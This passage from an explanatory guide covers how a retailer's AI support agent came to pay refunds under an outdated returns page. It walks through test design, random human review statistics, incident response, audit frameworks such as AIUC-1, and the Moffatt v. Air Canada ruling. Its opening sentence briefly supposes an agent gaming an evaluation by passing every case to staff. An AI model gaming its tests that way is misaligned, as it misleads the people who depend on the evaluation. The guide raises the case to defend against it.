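The third question also protects against gaming, because an agent that handed every case to staff would fail it. Singh and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their benchmark, where a program that always answers "zero" or "none" scores 1.7%.

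The expected answers to test questions have to be updated when the policy changes. Wang and colleagues evaluate each answer against the passages the agent retrieved for it, rather than using fixed sets of test questions, because LinkedIn's help content changes constantly and the agent works in more than 36 languages. This avoids an outdated answer key, but it would still accept the outdated answer "60 days" whenever the agent retrieved the old returns page.

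The retailer has few enough rules to keep its answer key current. Software can take each expected answer from the returns policy manager's entry for that purchase date, so changing a rule also updates the tests. Singh and colleagues do much the same in their simulation, where ordinary code computes the correct answers from a complete record of changes.

The wording of the questions should vary from day to day. Suppose the old page ranks first for only 10% of the ways customers ask about returns. Five wordings have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of exposing the fault. Five new wordings each day would raise the chance to 93% by the fifth day, while repeating the same five could leave it at 41%.

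Real customer messages are the best source of wordings. Jiang and colleagues condensed 2,320 user messages into 1,512 distinct questions. They preferred these to questions generated from the documentation, which tend to cover only what the documents contain.

### Random human review

Test questions can find only the kinds of error that somebody anticipated. To find others, people have to review a random sample of real answers, including answers that passed every automatic check, because reviewing only the answers the checks flagged can't reveal what they miss.

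Suppose reviewers find no failures in 300 random answers. The true failure rate may still be above zero. The highest rate p that would produce a clean sample of n answers at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 answers, this gives 0.99%, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Finding a few failures raises the limit:

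| Failures found in 300 answers | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

If the agent writes 10,000 answers a week, a limit of 1% still allows up to 100 wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without a failure. The formula holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1.2%.

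An error-free overall sample may also be weak evidence about the riskiest answers. If only 15 of the 300 involved refunds, the limit for refunds alone would be 18%. The retailer should draw a separate random sample of refund decisions.

By the same arithmetic, some published rates look doubtful. Wang and colleagues report a hallucination rate below 0.1% for LinkedIn's full agent in a simulation, compared with 5.3% for ordinary RAG. They ran each of 100 support interactions several times. Repeated runs of the same question aren't independent, and even 100 independent answers without a failure would bring the upper limit on the hallucination rate down only to about 3%.

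#### Reviews of a live support agent

T-Tech's agent has some of the most detailed published results from human review. In an eight-day trial comparing it with the company's older scripted bot, assessors reviewed random samples of conversations without knowing which system had produced them. Their reviews continued after launch.

| Review | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors, trial | 722 conversation segments | 0.7% (95% range: 0.3% to 1.6%) |
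| Any error, trial | 747 interactions across both systems | 9.3%, compared with 25.9% for the scripted bot |
| Any error, after launch | 13,615 consultations | 12.07% |

The 0.7% comes from only about five segments, but even the top of its range is well below the company's 5% limit. The 12.07% includes minor errors, so it should be compared with the trial's 9.3%. The increase might mean that the agent got worse, but Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers and how samples were chosen may also have changed.

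Average customer satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 for four weeks after launch, while about one in eight reviewed consultations contained an error. Steady satisfaction scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent's answers are right. The company also tracks the share of conversations that close without a human operator, which rose from 63.3% to 80.8% in the trial, but a conversation can close with the customer's problem unsolved.

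#### Changes in who reviews

A change of reviewers can look like a change in an agent's performance. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 scored recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The scores of two reviewers scoring recordings from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the agent's improvement seemed to stall. After adjusting for the reviewers, the researchers found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026.

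Suppose one of the retailer's reviewers marks 3% of answers as wrong and another would mark 7% of the same answers. If the stricter reviewer takes on half the work, the measured error rate rises from 3% to 5% even though the agent hasn't changed. The retailer can measure the difference between reviewers and correct for it by having both score some of the same answers each week.

Reviews also go out of date. The interview agent's reliability changed even between recorded updates, and Zhang and Esposito estimate that a review is of little use to a company after about five weeks. They call the estimate imprecise, and most of the agent's critical failures were sound and video going out of sync, which is unrelated to grounding. Still, the estimate is a reason for the retailer to review 60 answers every week, or 300 every five weeks, instead of 300 once a quarter.

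As an outside check, the researchers looked at support tickets. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues, which fits the improvement in the scores. Complaints would be much less useful for the refund error, because a customer who receives $120 by mistake has little reason to report it.

### Responding to a failure

In Zhang and Esposito's simple economic model, evaluation has no value to a company that can't act on the results. The retailer should therefore agree on a response procedure before launch and name someone with the authority to pause the agent. Suppose an employee questions the $120 refund on the afternoon of 25 July.

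#### Confirming the error

The staff member compares the refund with the systems of record and finds that the agent paid 15 days too late. Repeating the logged question with a test account shows whether the agent still makes the mistake.

The payment system holds all refunds that depend on the return window until the retailer has fixed the cause of the failure. The hold will delay some valid refunds, but the retailer can pay those later.

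#### Locating the stage at fault

The log shows that the model received version 3 of the returns page but not version 4. Its answer matches version 3, so the faults are in the source collection and retrieval, not in how the model processed the page.

For large numbers of failures, software can help with this step. Jiang and colleagues ask whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and whether the information exists anywhere in the collection:

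| Retrieved passages sufficient? | Information in the collection? | Likely fault if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model's reading |
| No | Yes | Retrieval |
| No | No | A missing document |

Their software checks for tool failures first, so that it doesn't classify an outage as a model error. After the researchers improved it, its diagnosis matched the experts' in 123 of 150 cases, up from 108. It was still wrong in about one in five cases, so a person should confirm a diagnosis before anyone changes the system.

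This method, unchanged, would probably report no fault for the refund error, because the old page counts as sufficient and the agent's answer matches it. The retailer should count only passages that are valid for the purchase date. The old page then becomes insufficient, and because the new one is in the collection, the software correctly reports a retrieval fault.

#### Withdrawing the source

The retailer then removes the old page from the agent's general search, but the rule stays in the archive so staff can handle purchases from late May until the repair is complete.

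Withdrawing a page can be slow if it requires rebuilding the index. When LinkedIn's index contained bad content, rebuilding it took hours, but Wang and colleagues report that redirecting questions to content known to be safe cut recovery to minutes. The refund agent could similarly take the return window directly from the approved policy while the indexing team works on the search.

The team should then search the index, the agent's stored notes and staff messages for any remaining copies of the old wording.

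#### Finding and correcting answers and payments

A search of the log finds the 1,400 answers since 1 June that used version 3. Software can sort them by purchase date and outcome:

| Customers | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before 1 June | 900 | None, because version 3 applied |
| Bought since 1 June, received a refund within 30 days | 320 | None, because the payment was due |
| Bought since 1 June, received a refund after 30 days | 60 | Record the loss and decide whether to reclaim it |
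| Bought since 1 June, still expect to have 60 days | 120 | Write to them with a decision |

Only 180 cases need attention. If the 60 mistaken refunds averaged $80, the retailer lost $4,800. The 120 customers waiting to return something may have relied on the answer and the link to the retailer's own page. Consumer law determines whether the retailer must honour the 60 days, so the returns policy manager should take legal advice before anyone writes to these customers. Staff should also search for other answers that gave "60 days" to customers who bought since 1 June, in case the number came from an email or a stored note.

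This search would matter even more if an outdated rule had been too strict instead, because customers whom the agent wrongly refused may never have complained. The log might be the only way to find them.

Public accounts of real incidents rarely include this information. Amazon, for example, did not say whether its AI tool had given other engineers the same advice from the outdated wiki.

#### Repairing the source and adding a test

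The returns policy manager gives the old rule an end date of 31 May. The web team combines both rules on one page and titles it in customers' everyday words. The indexing team then refreshes the index and confirms that the new text is searchable.

The retailer then adds the failed case to the daily tests, along with a purchase from 31 May to check that the repair hasn't broken the old rule. It should run these tests several times on both the repaired system and an unchanged copy, because a single correct answer might have occurred without the repair. When Jiang and colleagues reran their assistant without changing anything, about a quarter of its responses differed.

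They used such comparisons to test a new prompt on 288 questions, aiming to stop the assistant from asking for details it didn't need. It did so less often, but it also failed more often to ask for details it did need. Improvements outnumbered new problems by about four to one. The study doesn't show how well document repairs work in live use, because no corrected document had yet reached the live assistant.

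Once the tests pass, the retailer can lift the hold on refunds and check its other policies for old pages with no end date.

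## Judging whether an organisation's controls are adequate

The retailer's staff can search its logs and rerun its tests. An auditor, a buyer or a regulator usually sees much less, perhaps written policies, a test report and a certificate. All of these can be genuine even if the company's agent still pays refunds under an old rule. Outsiders therefore need to know what each document covers, and then ask for a demonstration of the controls.

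### What the main frameworks ask for

#### NIST's generative AI profile

The US standards agency publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk, with a supplement for generative AI known as AI 600-1. This supplement, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), gives each suggested action a code, so an auditor can ask about them one by one. These are the most relevant to grounding:

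| Code | Suggested action |
|---|---|
| MS-2.5-003 | Review and verify sources and citations in the system's outputs, before launch and during monitoring |
| MS-2.5-005 | Verify that the data for retrieval-augmented generation "is grounded" |
| MP-2.3-003 | Use fact-checking techniques and document them, especially when information comes from multiple or unknown sources |
| MP-2.3-001 | Compare outputs with known correct answers |

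The retailer could carry out MS-2.5-003 and still miss the refund error, because the old returns page was a real source and supported the answer. It might find the error by carrying out MS-2.5-005, but NIST doesn't explain what "grounded" means for a collection of documents. A company could take it to mean either that every document has a known origin or that every document is correct, so an auditor should ask which meaning the company used. The comparison with correct answers would expose the error, provided the answer key contains the new rule.

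#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has more than 50 controls in six areas, according to security specialist Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The reliability area, which covers hallucinations and tool calls, has only four sections, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*.

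Control D001 concerns safeguards against hallucinated outputs. *AI grounding verification*, a guide from Prediction Guard, which sells such safeguards, quotes the control as requiring "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". Such evidence proves that a check exists but not that it works well. A buyer should also ask what share of unsupported claims the check catches and how many supported claims it wrongly flags.

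Control D002 requires outside experts to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces the control, lists the evidence a company should provide. The evaluation report has to cover the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for fixing problems, and the company must keep records of the assessors' qualifications and independence.

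Results from outside tests are much better evidence than a configuration file, but a fault can begin and end between two tests. By 25 July, customers had been getting the wrong rule from the old returns page for 54 days. If tests are 91 days apart and a fault starts at a random time, the chance that a test falls within a 54-day fault is 54/91, or 59%. Even if a test does fall within the fault, a tester who looks only for invented content would pass the answer "60 days".

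The remaining reliability controls, D003 and D004, cover tool calls. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, illustrates them with a refund agent. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence includes the agent's permissions, transaction limits and tool-call records, as well as an independent test that attempts unauthorised actions.

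The mistaken $120 refund could meet all of these requirements. The agent had permission to pay refunds, used the right tool and stayed below the $150 limit, but it based the payment on the wrong policy.

AIUC released a new version of AIUC-1 on 15 July 2026, so buyers should check which version a certificate refers to. Comparisons with other frameworks can also be out of date. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its own controls with the version for the second quarter of 2026 and counted seven AI-specific controls that AIUC-1 lacked. It names five of the seven, including one on the relevance of training data, but none of them concerns the age of retrieved documents.

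#### The FINOS catalogue

The entry on RAG grounding failures from FINOS carries the label "DEV", for a development version, so its wording may change. Besides lost caveats, it covers answers that contradict the retrieved documents, fill gaps with incorrect general knowledge, give advice beyond what the agent may offer, or sound too certain. It links these failures to four controls:

| Control | Would it catch the refund error? |
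|---|---|
| Acceptance testing before launch and after material changes | Only if the test answers contain the new rule |
| Logs, traces and metrics for every layer of the system | Only if the logs record which version of a page the agent used |
| Human feedback on outputs | Perhaps, though a customer who gains $120 is unlikely to complain |
| Automatic evaluation by a language model, including grounding | No, if the evaluator sees only the old page |

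A company could build good controls from this list, but an auditor who only confirms that all four exist would learn little about whether the agent uses the right policy.

### Current sources and named owners

The frameworks above mostly cover whether an answer matches its sources. They provide much less on how to tell whether those sources are still accurate, or who must correct them.

| Text | Do answers match sources? | Are sources current? | Does each source have an owner? |
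|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Yes | Only in a definition | No, though it recommends regular contact with those responsible for inputs |
| AIUC-1, D001.1 and D002 | Yes | No | No |
| FINOS entry on grounding failures | Yes | No | No |

NIST comes close to a freshness requirement in its definition of high-integrity information, which "creates reasonable expectations about when its validity may expire", but none of its suggested actions sets a limit on a document's age. NIST also recommends recording timestamps when third parties change content, but a page's edit date doesn't show whether the content still applies.

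The profile's purpose is part of the explanation. Its working group concentrated on governance, testing before launch, incident disclosure and content provenance (where content came from and how it has changed). Much of the provenance material deals with deepfakes and other synthetic media. A policy page can be out of date even if its origin is fully documented.

AIUC-1 includes ownership, but in a more general form. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a company that sells customer-service agents, lists documented ownership among the standard's accountability requirements. A company could meet such a requirement by naming a head of AI who might not know that the returns policy had changed.

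In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC goes further than these controls. It recommends including retrieval sources in the evidence for a high-risk system, and reassessing the system when those sources change. This would help if the retailer connected its agent to a new website. It might not have helped on 1 June, when the policy changed but the old page stayed the same. A change in the facts that a source describes also needs to trigger a reassessment.

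Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, is a clear exception to the pattern. It says in its principles for AI financial products that outputs should be up to date, and that a product should show how current its information is and warn users when it may be outdated. But it doesn't require a named owner for each source. Technical guidance can also be more specific than governance frameworks. For example, AWS advises flagging content that exceeds a staleness threshold.

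An auditor can supply most of what any of these frameworks lacks by adding the maximum age allowed for each source and the name of the person who must correct it.

### The company behind AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance available to certified companies. Outside auditors assess the other evidence, but AIUC accredits them, and the company seeking certification chooses which one to hire. AIUC also earns more when more companies pass. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

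Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and inflated ratings followed. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which had no comparable obligation to pay when a highly rated bond failed.

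How much it matters depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose an agent has weak controls. AIUC would lose money by certifying and insuring it if

r × p × L > m

Here r is the share of a claim that AIUC pays, p is the chance that the weak controls lead to a claim, L is the size of the claim, and m is what AIUC earns from the client after its other costs. If there is a 10% chance of a $1 million claim and AIUC earns $60,000, paying the whole claim gives it an expected loss of $100,000, so it should turn the client away. If it pays only 20% of the claim, the expected loss is $20,000, and certifying the agent is profitable.

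AIUC may not carry all of the risk. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Insurers there would then have their own reason to examine AIUC's tests, which could be a useful check. But the founders' argument is about AIUC's losses, so buyers should ask what share of the risk AIUC keeps.

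The argument is also weaker for grounding failures than for disasters. The retailer's 60 mistaken refunds cost it $4,800, which may be too little to claim on a policy. Customers whom an agent wrongly refuses may never complain, so their losses might never lead to a claim. An insurer can therefore receive few claims even when certified agents give many people outdated answers.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should "never substitute" for an institution's own judgement. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers could create false confidence across many companies at once. The standard has gained support from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, which announced a joint certification with AIUC in October 2026, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC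 2, a widely used report on a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). AICPA's involvement may bring more outside scrutiny, but AIUC still has an interest in selling insurance.

A buyer can still use the certificate as evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because AIUC-1 lets the vendor decide what counts as an agent. The buyer should also request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

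Even a careful audit of a vendor may not cover the buyer's own documents. If the retailer had bought its refund agent from a certified vendor, the old returns page would still have been on the retailer's website. AIUC makes a similar point to the Financial Stability Board: a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has configured the system properly.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

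An early ruling on this question concerned Air Canada's refund policy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days and did not get the discount.

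In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

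The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but that did not protect the airline. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A retailer that relies on a link or a general warning to correct its agent's mistakes should expect the same objection.

The decision has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it "is not a court decision". Air Canada mentioned contract terms that might have helped it but never produced them, so a company with stronger evidence might do better. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case can't show whether the error came from an outdated source, the search or the chatbot's wording.

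#### Reliance on an outdated return window

The requirement of reliance would separate some of the retailer's customers from others. Consider two people who bought headphones on 10 June and heard from the agent that they had 60 days to return them:

| When the customer asked | What the wrong answer changed |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The customer could still have returned the headphones by 10 July, but waited because of the answer |
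| 25 July | The window had already closed, so the answer did not cause the customer to miss it |

Under the tribunal's reasoning, the customer who asked on 5 July has a much stronger claim, because damages are meant to put people in the position they would have been in without the false statement. The other customer might still be able to claim for a different loss, such as the cost of posting the headphones back. Other consumer laws may also protect both customers, and the rules differ between countries.

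Since the test in this case was reasonable care, records showing that the retailer named an owner, tested the new rule and corrected the page quickly would support its defence. A policy document that nobody followed could weaken that defence.

The retailer may be able to recover some of its loss from the agent's vendor, depending on their contract. NIST recommends that such contracts clearly assign liability and responsibility for incidents. But a company can't assume that such a contract will keep customers from suing it. In *Moffatt*, the customer's claim was against the airline whose website gave the answer.

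#### Personal data

Data-protection law adds a separate duty when an agent uses facts about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use the data for.

Unlike the returns policy, a customer's purchase date is personal data, and so is the agent's stored note that a named customer can return headphones until 9 August. Correcting a wrong purchase date in the order database may leave that note unchanged. An auditor should therefore ask the retailer to correct a fact about a test customer, then show that every copy of that fact and every conclusion based on it has changed.

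This duty doesn't require the retailer to erase records of its mistakes. A log entry showing that the agent told a customer "60 days" on 25 July is accurate, as long as nobody treats it as the current rule. The retailer still needs a lawful reason and a time limit for keeping the entry.

### Demonstrations to ask for

An auditor can test the most important controls in a few days, using test customers and a test product that nobody can buy. Before signing a contract, a buyer should secure the right to run these tests. NIST recommends contract clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes.

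| Demonstration | Satisfactory result |
|---|---|
| The source's owner changes the return window for the test product | The agent follows the new rule within the company's own time limit |
| Someone corrects a typing error on the old test page, giving it a newer date | The agent still applies each rule to the right purchases |
| The owner withdraws the only page that answers a test question | The agent declines or passes the case to staff |
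| Staff refund a test order by hand while the agent is waiting for a photo | The software blocks a second payment |
| The auditor picks an old page version from the log | Staff can list every answer and payment that relied on it |
| The auditor picks several sources and contacts their owners | Each owner accepts responsibility and can show when they last verified the source |

In the first demonstration, the owner should start with an approved policy change and follow the company's normal process. If a developer edited the index directly, the test would skip withdrawing the old page, which is the step that failed at the retailer. The auditor should write the questions, in several wordings, and stop timing only when the agent answers all of them correctly. The agent should also pay or refuse a test refund under the new rule.

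The auditor should choose when the change happens. If the index refreshes at midnight, a company that makes the change at 11:55 p.m. can show a delay of five minutes. With a refresh every T hours and changes at random times, the wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The longest wait in n separate trials will average

n × T / (n + 1)

With a daily refresh, the delay in a single trial averages 12 hours. The longest delay in five trials averages 20 hours and is a better guide to what customers may face.

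A company can pass all six demonstrations and still make errors elsewhere. NIST warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, so the auditor should also review a random sample of real answers. The test system must have the same model, prompt, index settings and permissions as the live system, or the results may not apply to the live system.

The number of owners to contact depends on how many missing owners the auditor is willing to overlook. If one source in five has no active owner, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing the problem. A sample of 20 reduces that to about 1%. The auditor should draw the sample from the agent's log of pages retrieved in the past month, because the log can include forgotten pages that were never in the source register.
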